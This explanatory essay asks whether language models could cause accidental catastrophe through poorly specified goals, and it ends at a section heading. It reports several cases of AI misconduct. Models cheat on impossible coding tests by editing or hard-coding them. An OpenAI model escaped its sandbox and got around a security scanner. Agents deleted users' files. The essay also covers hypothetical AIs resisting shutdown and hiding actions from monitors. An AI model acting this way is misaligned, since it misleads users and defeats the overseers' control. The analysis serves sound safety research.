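# Could a Misaligned Language Model Cause Catastrophe by Accident While Pursuing a Poorly Specified Goal?

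## What it would mean for a language model to cause catastrophe by accident

An accidental AI catastrophe is a disaster that nobody asked for and that the AI system causing it does not value for its own sake. In the usual account, people give a powerful machine a badly stated goal, and the machine pursues it exactly as stated, doing harm that nobody would have accepted. The people who developed this account were thinking about machines that did not yet exist. The most capable systems today are language models, which learn from human writing and mostly do what people mean, and researchers disagree about how much of the original worry applies to them. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how developers make a language model, which of several things counts as its goal, and how broadly to define "accident".

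### From text prediction to agents

A language model begins as a predictor of text. Developers collect an enormous quantity of writing, cut it into tokens (words or parts of words), and have a neural network guess each token from the ones before it. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training adjusts the network's internal numbers, $\theta$, to make this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

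Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Better guesses make the total lower. The formula doesn't measure whether the network helps anyone or gets anything done. But guessing what people will write next takes a good deal of information about what they know, want and mean, and the network learns much of it in training. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, argue that current models seem human because this stage trains them to imitate people, which gives them roughly human-like goals, at least in conversation.

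A model trained only to predict text may follow a question with five more questions, because the internet is full of lists of questions. So developers train it further to act as a helpful assistant. They first train it on examples of good answers. Then they ask people to compare pairs of the model's own answers, and adjust the network towards the kind that people prefer. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score, and here the score stands in for a person's approval.

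More recent models go through another round of training, in which a program scores their outputs. Developers set problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks that come with tests. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, and training reinforces whatever reasoning ended in a correct answer. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximise the expected score $\mathbb{E}[R(y)]$ over the model's outputs $y$. If a program that merely recognises the test cases scores as well as a program that works, training reinforces both equally. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Salib and Goldstein liken this stage to the training of AlphaZero, which mastered board games with strategies people sometimes could not understand, and they warn that it could move models away from the habits they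 learned by imitation.

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers wrap it in a program that treats some of its text as commands. The model writes a command, such as one to list the files in a folder, and the program runs it and adds the result to the text. The model then writes another command, and the process repeats for dozens or thousands of steps until the model writes that the job is finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that "can act in the world with limited human oversight", and adds that they have become more reliable but are still prone to basic errors. The program may run an agent's mistaken command before anyone notices the error, whereas a chatbot's reader has a chance to catch a mistake before acting on it.

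### Three things that go by the name of "goal"

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program so that its tests pass. When people speak of the agent's goal, they could mean at least three things.

The instruction is what the user typed, in this case "get the tests to pass". The training score is the number that developers used, perhaps months earlier, to reinforce some behaviours over others. Scoring is over by the time the user types anything, so the score matters only through the habits it reinforced. The pursued goal is the outcome that the model's behaviour actually steers towards as it works. Nobody wrote this goal down. It might be working software, or it might be passing tests, however obtained. On most jobs these two goals lead to the same actions, so they are hard to tell apart until the model faces a case where the actions would differ, for instance when it has permission to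 edit the tests.

A goal is misspecified when its statement, in a prompt or in a training score, differs from what the people who set it wanted. The goal a model actually pursues can differ from the stated goal even when the statement is accurate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of research on how people might lose control of AI, summarises an argument that training on human feedback will encourage reward hacking, misaligned goals represented inside the model, and power-seeking as a way to achieve those goals. Reward hacking exploits a fault in the score, so a better score might remove it, but a misaligned internal goal could remain after the score is fixed.

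A language model may not have a single goal. It may steer towards one outcome under one prompt and a different outcome under the next. The accident scenario requires only that the model's behaviour stays directed at some outcome throughout one long task, and that the model finds another route when one is blocked.

### Wiener's warning

The worry predates language models by about sixty years. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in a lecture in December 1959 and published it the next spring in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began with an existing checkers program that adjusted its strategy using the record of its past games. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener took this as proof that a machine can escape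 its maker's full control without malice or mystery, by learning something its maker does not know.

Wiener then asked what happens when such a machine has the wrong purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight a nuclear war has to learn from war games because it can't practice on real wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may arrive at a policy that wins under those rules but destroys the country. Wiener compared this to folk tales in which magic tends to grant wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after factory machinery kills his son.

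In the article, Wiener warned that the purpose put into the machine had better be the one people really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". This warning is often quoted without its condition, which is that the machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere efficiently once they have started it. A badly stated purpose does little harm in a slow machine. Wiener compared the overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, the factory owner can halt production whenever he likes but does not find out in time that he should.

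### The paperclip cases

The best-known version of the story comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) first uses paperclips to illustrate how arbitrary a machine's motives could be. A superintelligence's sole goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. The paper later describes how such a machine could come about by accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

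A superintelligence with a mistaken goal might not let its programmers correct it. Bostrom argues that a system judges its options, including changing its goal, by the goal it has now. If it wants X and expects that switching to Y would bring about less X, it has a reason to refuse the switch. Bostrom offered this as good news, since a system that starts out friendly would stay that way, but the same reasoning applies to a mistaken goal. He also limited the argument to systems with a definite, declared top goal, and conceded that humans may not be built like that. Language models may not be either. Nobody writes a top goal into them, so we would need separate evidence that a model with the wrong goal would defend it. The same paper suggests that people could ask the superintelligence to work out what they had really meant, an idea that sounds much less exotic now than it did in 2003.

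Giving the endless maximiser a fixed number of paperclips to make would not necessarily prevent catastrophe. In an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, retold by Salib and Goldstein, a machine's goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them and counts them, but because it can never be fully certain of the count, it keeps counting and eventually converts the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips more accurately.

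Suppose the goal assigns a value of 1 to the outcome "exactly one million paperclips" and 0 to everything else. After the first count, there is still a small probability $\varepsilon$ that the number is wrong, so stopping has an expected value of $1 - \varepsilon$. Another check would lower the probability of error to $\varepsilon'$, raising the expected value to $1 - \varepsilon'$. The machine therefore keeps checking, however small the improvement, because the goal assigns no value to the resources that checking uses up. If the goal subtracted a penalty $c$ for each check, the machine would stop as soon as $\varepsilon - \varepsilon' < c$. A person who orders paperclips assumes some such penalty but would never think to mention it.

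So a modest target does not by itself limit the means. In the endless case the programmers specified the wrong quantity, whereas here the quantity is right but the goal leaves out how much certainty is worth. The derivation assumes that the machine acts on any difference in expected value, however small. That is a strong assumption about any real system and a doubtful one about a language model. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine current models recounting paperclips in this way. But they are right that the catastrophe comes from the machine doing well at what it was built to do, not from a malfunction. In both cases the machine also ends up gathering resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, generalised this tendency into the thesis of instrumental convergence, according to which agents with very different final goals pursue similar intermediate ones.

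### The argument in five premises

With the thought experiments stripped away, the case that a language model could cause a catastrophe by accident rests on five claims about some task at some time:

1. The stated goal, in the prompt or in the training score, differs from what the people who set it meant.
2. Where the statement and the meaning part, the system acts on the statement.
3. It pursues the goal hard enough that harmful means become attractive.
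4. It does not stop when the harm is visible.
5. The harm reaches catastrophic scale before people stop it.

Premise 1 is almost certainly true in general, because no instruction lists everything its author cares about. But people regularly give each other incomplete instructions without much trouble. Such instructions become more worrying with premise 2, and the argument also needs premise 3, because a literal-minded system that gives up easily is only a nuisance. Wiener's bottle factory fully meets the first two premises without the later ones. Making bottles requires no harmful means beyond making more bottles, and the loss is limited to one bankrupt owner. Wiener's war-playing machine would meet all five premises if it controlled real missiles.

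Because the argument needs every premise, the probability of catastrophe from one task is a product:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(1)\cdot P(2\mid 1)\cdot P(3\mid 1,2)\cdot P(4\mid 1,2,3)\cdot P(5\mid 1,2,3,4)$$

A sceptic who can show that any one factor is tiny has shown that catastrophe is unlikely on that task. But the five factors can't be estimated separately and multiplied as though they were unrelated. Whatever makes a system pursue a target hard probably also makes it slower to stop, so $P(4\mid 1,2,3)$ may be a good deal higher than the chance that an ordinary model ignores visible harm in ordinary use. The product also covers only a single task, and agents carry out a great many.

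### What counts as an accident

An accidental catastrophe is harm on a catastrophic scale that no person asked for and that the system does not value for its own sake. "Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold, but mass death would qualify, as would lasting damage to something a whole society depends on. Under this definition, harm can be accidental even if the system foresaw it. Everyday usage is stricter about foresight, and some of the hard cases depend on that difference.

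Harm that a person asks for does not meet the definition's condition about people. If someone tells a model to help release a pathogen and it complies, that is misuse, which the *International AI Safety Report* treats as a separate risk category, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The boundary between misuse and accident is not always clear. Suppose a criminal asks an agent to knock a rival's website offline, and the agent does so by disabling a network that also serves several hospitals. The criminal asked for harm, but not for anything like this. By the definition, the additional harm is an accident, and it happens in the way the five premises describe, through a narrow request to an agent indifferent to everything outside that request.

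A model with hidden aims is harder to classify. If it secretly values the harm itself, the harm is no accident. But its secret aim might be harmless, such as keeping its present goals from being changed, with the damage as a by-product. That case meets the definition, because nobody asked for the damage and the model does not value it for its own sake. Premise 2 still excludes it from the accident argument, which concerns a system that acts on the goal people stated, whereas this model acts on a different goal while appearing to serve them.

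### Plain error: the file deletions of 2026

Anyone would call it an accident when an agent misreads a folder boundary. Agents did this several times in 2026, and news reports often group these cases with the paperclip story.

In early November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his entire current syllabus. Baude came back from lunch to a message from Claude, which PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) prints in Polish. In it, Claude said that it had deleted the files by accident, that nobody could restore them, and that it had found one incorrect citation while checking the pages. However, Baude was able to restore the files from Dropbox,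 a file-storage service. Claude blamed its "own carelessness", but the technical cause is not public.

A developer's loss of files in September has a clearer mechanism but worse sourcing, because the account comes from a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data, and most of the work went well. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the failure happened while the agent was rebuilding a testing environment. That environment contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but point elsewhere. The agent treated them as real folders, so the deletion followed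 them out of the test area and into the working files. The French-language report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the fault to a clean-up script that the agent had written. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had told the agent to change only the copy and not the original, though nobody has independently verified the account.

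These cases meet few of the five premises. Baude wanted new page numbers and said so. If Cross's version is right, the developer went further and stated the very limit that the script then crossed. Premises 1 and 2 don't apply, because there was no gap between what the users said and what they meant. Premise 3 isn't met either, because deleting a syllabus does nothing for page numbers. As for premise 4, no report suggests that either agent detected the damage while it was happening and carried on. Only premise 5 gets any support, and only on a small scale. The developer's files were gone within minutes, and the deletion also wrecked the project's Git repository, the record of past versions from which a programmer would normally recover them. This met Wiener's condition about fast and irrevocable action, even though nothing was wrong with the purpose the agent was given.

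The agent's response to an obstacle would distinguish this kind of error from the pursuit of a bad goal. If file permissions had blocked the script, it would have stopped with an error message, and the agent would have had no reason to try another route, because losing the files didn't serve its goals. If the harmful step did serve its goals, the agent would have a reason to look for a way around the obstacle. Stories like this one, including Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, therefore provide little evidence about paperclip-style danger. They are better evidence of how much damage an agent's permissions allow. An equally stupid bug in an agent that controlled a power grid could do enormous harm. That would be an accidental catastrophe by the definition, but it would not depend on the first four premises.

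### Recklessness, and the border with takeover

Now suppose the agent does notice signs that a server belongs to somebody else while looking for a faster way to finish a task, and it continues anyway. Most people would call a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child reckless, even though he didn't want to hit anyone. The definition still counts the agent's case as an accident, because nobody requested the harm and the agent gains nothing from the harm itself. The definition is deliberately this broad because Premise 4 describes exactly this behaviour. Covering only unforeseen harm would exclude most of what the accident argument predicts, along with real cases such as the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

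The hardest case is a system with a harmless goal and a plan in which people are an obstacle. They might switch the system off, correct its goal, or use resources the plan needs, so it takes away their ability to interfere. Bostrom's 2003 paper says a superintelligence could do this by killing other agents, persuading them to change their behaviour, or blocking their attempts to stop it. The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose argument appears in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, holds that a misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity because doing so helps with a wide range of objectives.

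If a system disempowers people only as a means to a poorly specified goal, the result is an accident by the letter of the definition, because no person asked for it. Yet it would look like a takeover to anyone living through it, with planning, resistance to shutdown and perhaps deception. Moral philosophers have long distinguished harm that someone foresees as a side effect from harm that someone uses as a means, and most regard the second kind, which includes this disempowerment, as intended. Salib and Goldstein describe the classic fear as AI destroying humanity "either deliberately or as an unintended consequence". Both descriptions fit here, because the system acts deliberately but the people who set its goal did not intend the result.

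A system's behaviour may not reveal whether it seeks control for its own sake or only as a means to finish its task. The machine that has to be sure of its million paperclips would never hand control back, because it could never be sure enough that the task was done, and a machine that sought control for its own sake would behave the same way. Training could also blur the distinction. If access and resources help on thousands of training tasks, reinforcement may produce a model that seeks them for their own sake, whether or not the current task calls for them.

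"Accident" describes how the harm relates to what people asked for and what the system values, while "takeover" describes what the system does to the people around it. The paperclip maximiser is both, as are many scenarios in the literature on loss of control. For example, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument, which the same review summarises, is explicitly about losing control to AI, and in it developers inadvertently produce the misaligned system through ordinary training techniques.

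The overlap matters for prevention because it affects how well monitoring works. A monitor has a fair chance of catching a reckless agent that isn't hiding anything, because the agent's actions appear in the logs. An agent that has come to treat its overseers as an obstacle will also try to control what the logs record, even if its only goal is to make paperclips.

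## Whether understanding what people mean protects against literal obedience

Premise 2 of the accident argument holds that when a stated goal differs from what the person meant, the system acts on the stated goal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes this gap for users of AI agents. A user has an intent $I$, which includes constraints too obvious to mention and alternatives the user has already rejected, but types a prompt $P$ that captures only part of it. The agent works to satisfy $P$. If it meets $P$ to the letter while violating $I$, it exploits the prompt the way a reward-hacking model exploits its training score.

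The same paper cites a theorem by Skalse and coauthors showing that, unless the score or the true objective is constant, some change in behaviour will raise the score while giving people less of what they wanted. Careful wording therefore can't completely close the gap between the score and the true objective. But the theorem shows only that exploits exist, and an agent need not use them. It could treat $P$ as evidence about $I$, much as a new employee treats a hurried note from a manager. Researchers were debating whether a highly intelligent machine would interpret its instructions this way long before machines could read ordinary language.

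### The nanny and the genie

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued that a family of thought experiments about well-meant goals is self-contradictory. In one, programmers tell an AI to maximise human happiness and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In another, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI that learned to recognise happiness from smiling faces covers the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Loosemore objected that these stories require a machine too intelligent for anyone to stop that is still obtuse enough to mistake a forced drip for benevolence.

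Loosemore's main argument is that such a machine would know its own reasoning is fallible, because its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. When the programmers protest that the drip is a mistake, the machine therefore has good reason to suspect that its reasoning went wrong. It could press on only if its designers had built in what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which treats any conclusion the machine reaches as beyond question. He argues that a superintelligent machine could not tolerate the conflict between that doctrine and its knowledge of its own fallibility, and would redesign itself to weigh many soft constraints at once, as human minds do.

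Yudkowsky considered adding code that checks the machine's plans against its programmers' wishes, but warned that the machine might satisfy the check by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that must consult people before acting would rewire them before consulting them. They had different checks in mind. Yudkowsky's example had the machine maximise its programmers' satisfaction, which rewiring would raise, while Loosemore's check required the machine to get permission before acting.

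Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013, in an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". A genie may understand your wish better than you do, but that is a fact about its beliefs, and what it does with them depends on its goals. Suppose a system picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

where $U$ scores outcomes by the goal the system actually has. Every kind of fallibility on Loosemore's list affects the expectation, $\mathbb{E}$. Now suppose the system becomes certain that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. It has learned something about its programmers, but this changes its choice only if $U$ already gives some weight to what they meant. A commenter in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* pointed to the same gap: a machine can be humble about its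 logic without ever doubting its goal.

Bensinger objected to the obvious remedy of making $U$ refer to the programmers' intentions. Programmers have to install that goal in an early version of the system that doesn't yet understand the words, so they must define "what we meant" themselves. The system then keeps following any mistake in their definition, even after it has become clever enough to notice the mistake.

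Loosemore objected that this changed the subject. In the scenarios he was attacking, the machine's actual goal is to make people happy, and that goal includes checking with them. His critics replied that giving a machine that goal is the whole difficulty. The critics had the stronger argument, since Loosemore never showed that intelligence alone makes a system act on its understanding of what people meant. But he was right to doubt that advanced AI had to be a logic engine with one explicit goal. Language models, whose knowledge and tendencies are spread across billions of parameters, look more like his alternative.

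### What changes once a machine can read

Developers build language models in the opposite order from the one Bensinger assumed. They first train the model on text, which gives it a good grasp of what people mean, and then shape what it does. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this had removed part of the old difficulty.

Barnett said that MIRI's researchers had never expected AI to misunderstand human values. On his reading, they had said it would be hard to produce a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the example of the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey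 Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Yet GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what Barnett intended rather than what he literally typed. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was bad and read the answer. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he agreed that the problem of making a system care was still unsolved.

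Yudkowsky replied that getting human values into a system's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that MIRI had always meant preferences. He argued that because human wishes are complicated, developers have to put something complicated into the system's preferences, and a model's ability to predict human judgements doesn't put it there. He compared the progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which a working machine might use but which were never the obstacle. Bensinger added that a program could consult GPT-4 about what is good, but it could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. Another participant thought this comparison unfair because a language model built into the system shares its reasoning and context, unlike a stranger on the phone.

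Soares thought sensible answers to everyday dilemmas were weak evidence. Many people know to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. It is much harder to name a goal that remains good when a very powerful system pursues it to the limit, and small errors in a model's understanding of human judgement might then grow into large ones.

These replies distinguish predicting what people want from preferring it, but the distinction is less clear in an actual assistant. The model predicts what a helpful assistant would write next and the surrounding program carries it out, so accurately predicting helpful behaviour produces helpful behaviour. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences without having any. Another suggested that current models do care, and that the open question is whether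 they would still care when faced with competing concerns, unfamiliar situations and much heavier optimisation. For the accident argument, that question is more useful than whether a model "really" cares, because experiments can address it. In this practical sense, a model cares about what a user means to the extent that the user's meaning changes its behaviour even when other pressures conflict with it.

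### Goals written in plain language

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, makes the most detailed case for optimism about agents. Their language agents keep beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences in a file. A program feeds the relevant sentences to a language model, which writes the next plan, and the program carries it out. They describe an experiment by Park and coauthors in which such agents lived in a simulated town. One agent, Sam Moore, set out one morning to run for local office and spent the day canvassing his neighbours.

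The paper contrasts language agents with older systems that learned from a numerical score alone. One simulated robot was meant to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, but it was rewarded for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the red brick over. Another system earned points in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly. You could tell a language agent to "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model's common sense would rule out flipping. You could also tell it which features of a goal matter, whereas an older system would have to infer them from examples.

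Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put illustrative numbers on this. They start from a 2021 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of the chance that people permanently lose control, given human-level AI. It multiplies the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems then seek power (0.65), that this disempowers humanity (0.4), and that the result is an existential catastrophe (0.95):

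$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

If language agents cut the first and third factors tenfold and halve the second, the product falls to about 0.0005. With smaller cuts, it is about 0.019. The size of the cuts is a judgement that depends heavily on the assumption that the sentence in the file drives the agent.

A language agent's goal may be written as a sentence in a file, but developers use mathematical functions, including scores for finished programming tasks, to train the model that acts on it. A badly chosen score can do harm by making the model more inclined to finish tasks than the sentence would justify. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that language agents bypass misspecified scores because nobody encodes their goals in a mathematical function. Yet their own survey of the problem includes InstructGPT, a language model trained to answer harmless questions helpfully,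 which also explained how to steal without getting caught.

They do consider whether the underlying model might have goals of its own, but they find it hard to see how it could act on them. In their design, nobody tells the model that its outputs steer an agent, and anything it stored for later would sit in a readable file. That was a fair description of some agents built around GPT-4, but not of a model that developers have trained to use tools over long tasks and that comments on its own actions as it goes. Goldstein and Salib's later warning about score-based training applies to such models.

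An agent can go wrong even when it acts on the goal it was given. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent running a deep-sea mining vessel, out of contact with its operators, that discovers an intelligent form of life that the mining is harming. They concede that there is a real danger the agent would keep mining, but add that a human crew might too.

### An agent that has to make the tests pass

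Suppose a user tells a programming agent to "make all the tests pass". The agent could do this by repairing the code or by deleting the failing tests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would expect it to repair the code, because any good language model can infer that the user doesn't want the tests deleted. Bensinger would agree that the agent can infer this, but would ask whether training has made it act on that inference.

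An agent might delete the tests because it misunderstands what the user wants, perhaps thinking they are left over from an old version. A clearer instruction would fix that. It might instead understand what the user wants but not care, and delete the tests whenever that is more likely to succeed. Or it might care too little, so that it prefers to do what the user meant but would rather delete the tests than fail.

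A small model shows how these differ. Let $s$ be the strength of the agent's pull towards passing tests, $w$ the weight it gives to what the user meant, and $q$ the chance that an honest repair succeeds. Repairing the code is worth $qs$ to the agent, and deleting the tests is worth $s - w$. It deletes them when

$$w < (1-q)\,s$$

An agent that doesn't care has $w = 0$, and it cheats whenever success is uncertain. If $w = 0.3s$, the agent works honestly while its chance of success is above 70% and cheats below that. If $w$ is at least as large as $s$, it never cheats. An agent that fails to understand may have a large $w$ that never affects its choice, because it doesn't see the deletion as a violation. Real models don't compute this inequality, but it explains why we can learn little about the size of $w$ from good behaviour on easy jobs, which is most of the cooperation anyone sees from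 current models.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, in effect set $q$ to zero. They altered programming tests to contradict the written specification, then told models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any pass was a cheat. On one set of realistic repair tasks, in which a single altered test gave the wrong expected answer, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. On small self-contained problems with the same kind of alteration, it cheated 2.9% of the time.

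On small problems whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. That looks mostly like a misunderstanding about priorities, though even the loose prompt forbade changing the tests. On realistic tasks with contradictory tests, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%, and misunderstanding can't easily explain the rest. Some models left the tests alone and wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This is literal obedience, since it follows the ban on editing tests but defeats its purpose. Claude models mostly edited the tests, which violated both the wording and the purpose of the ban.

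When Zhong and colleagues let the models flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9%. An agent optimizing only for passing would gain nothing by flagging, so the user's meaning seems to have had some influence on GPT-5's behavior. The option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate much less.

Those models are now more than a year old. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on text games with planted opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden file containing the answer. Average cheating rates across all the games ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate experiment on three puzzles, most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating lowered the rate for every model tested, but not to zero. Without the ban, a model might reasonably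 treat reading a file as part of the game, so the cheating that continued despite the ban is more telling. The lower rate and the remaining cheating fit a model that cares too little about what people want better than one that doesn't care at all, because a ban gives an indifferent model no reason to hold back unless it expects to be punished.

### The genie in OpenAI's sandbox

In July 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that the genie who grants wishes too literally had appeared in practice. He was commenting on OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an internal model trained to work on its own for long periods. During an exercise on a public benchmark, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the messaging service Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site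 for sharing code. The model got around the restrictions on its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security scanner, saying openly that it was doing so. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored it with closer monitoring.

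Mowshowitz called this "the most classic alignment failure of all" and named Bensinger's essay and Yudkowsky's parable. OpenAI had found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and reported that training on this problem kept the model aligned for longer. Mowshowitz doubted that forgetting was the real problem and wrote that "goals are trumping instructions."

That reading requires that the model was still aware of the restriction when it broke it, understood that its users would object, and gave the task more weight than that understanding. The Slack case is weak evidence for this, because the model had two conflicting instructions and may simply have followed the wrong one. It also broke the letter of OpenAI's instructions, which a purely literal genie would not do. The scanner case is stronger evidence because the model knew it was getting around a safeguard, so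 forgetting the safeguard can't explain what it did, although it may not have understood that its users would object. Later incidents, in which models acknowledged a harm and carried on, bear more directly on that point.

Repeating the restriction late in a long run should remove most of the violations if the model breaks it mainly because it forgets. A reminder would help much less if the main cause were the drive to complete the task, and violations would then increase as the model ran out of honest ways to complete it. OpenAI's memory training was a rough version of this test, but its report doesn't give violation rates from before and after the training.

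## The case from current models' cooperative behaviour

A model that works around a security scanner is doing something unusual. People give language models vague, incomplete and badly worded requests all day long, and the models mostly work out what the person wanted. Some researchers think this everyday record is better evidence about the future than the incidents are. Their argument has four steps:

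1. A language model learns from human writing, and picks up broadly human aims along with human knowledge.
2. Training as an assistant then favours doing what people mean.
3. Models have stayed cooperative, or become more so, while growing much more capable.
4. So a future model, even a very capable one, will read a badly worded goal charitably.

If this is right, the accident argument fails at its second premise, that the system pursues the goal as stated even when this differs from what was meant. The later premises would also be weaker, since a model with ordinary human aims would be less inclined to use harmful means and quicker to stop when it saw harm.

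Few people defend all four steps. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso comes closest in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). Garriga-Alonso argues that "intent-alignment is basically happening" and that existing tools will probably suffice, but admits at the start to being less than fully convinced and invites readers to attack the post's weak points. Salib and Goldstein defend the first step but doubt that it will last. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is somewhere in between. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but still calls it a real risk that is not trivial to address.

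### Aims learned from human text

The classic argument for AI catastrophe relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The thesis alone justifies only caution. In Salib and Goldstein's reconstruction, the argument reaches catastrophe only with the stronger assumption that we should treat an AI's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. That assumption fails for language models because they learned to imitate people, most of whom wanted to survive.

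Amodei adds that a model comes out of its first stage of training with many human-like characters, or personas, and that later training mostly selects among them instead of installing a new goal. On this account, later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out a method from the goal alone. This matters a good deal for the accident argument, because the paperclip machine searches every possible action for the one that yields the most paperclips. A model that has learned how a purchasing manager gets paperclips will place an order, and may never generate the option of melting down the office furniture for metal.

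A human-like model could still be harmful. Salib and Goldstein point out that human beings are themselves a catastrophic risk to humanity, partly because they compete for scarce resources. Both authors also expect people and AI systems to compete, but this worry is more about conflict than accidents. Amodei's examples are closer to accidents. The training text includes a great deal of science fiction in which AIs rebel, and a model might base its expectations about itself on those stories. Or it might conclude that it is inside a video game whose object is to defeat all the other players, and could then do terrible harm without valuing harm at all.

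The more serious doubt is whether the inheritance survives score-based training, which Salib and Goldstein feared might make models "swerve back" towards alien strategies. A simple model shows what this would take. In one common form of reinforcement learning, developers maximise the score $R(y)$ of an output $y$ minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from the original imitating model $\pi_0$. The behaviour that does best under this rule is

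$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the imitating model would take the sensible route to a goal 99 times in 100 and use a loophole once. If both earn the same score, training doesn't change those odds. If the loophole earns one point more, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and it becomes more likely than the sensible route once $\beta$ falls below about 0.22. Training can therefore eliminate human-like habits if the score is faulty and developers train hard enough, but it largely preserves them if the score is fair.

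Garriga-Alonso replies that this mostly hasn't happened, despite ample opportunity. Developers apply more and more reinforcement learning, and the models "just get better at following developer intent". Reward hacking exists, but the post says there is much less of it than reinforcement learning should have produced, and that each release seems to reduce it further. A model that has cheated will also admit it when asked.

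However, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from the same month, reports a cheating rate of 35% on impossible programming tasks, even when the model was told to report infeasible tasks and not to hard-code the tests. The newer models in Roth and colleagues' text games also still cheated. So the shift that Salib and Goldstein feared has partly happened. Scored training has produced a persistent habit of cheating in models that otherwise still behave much like helpful people, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face suggests that this habit can matter outside tests.

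### What developers ask for and what training selects

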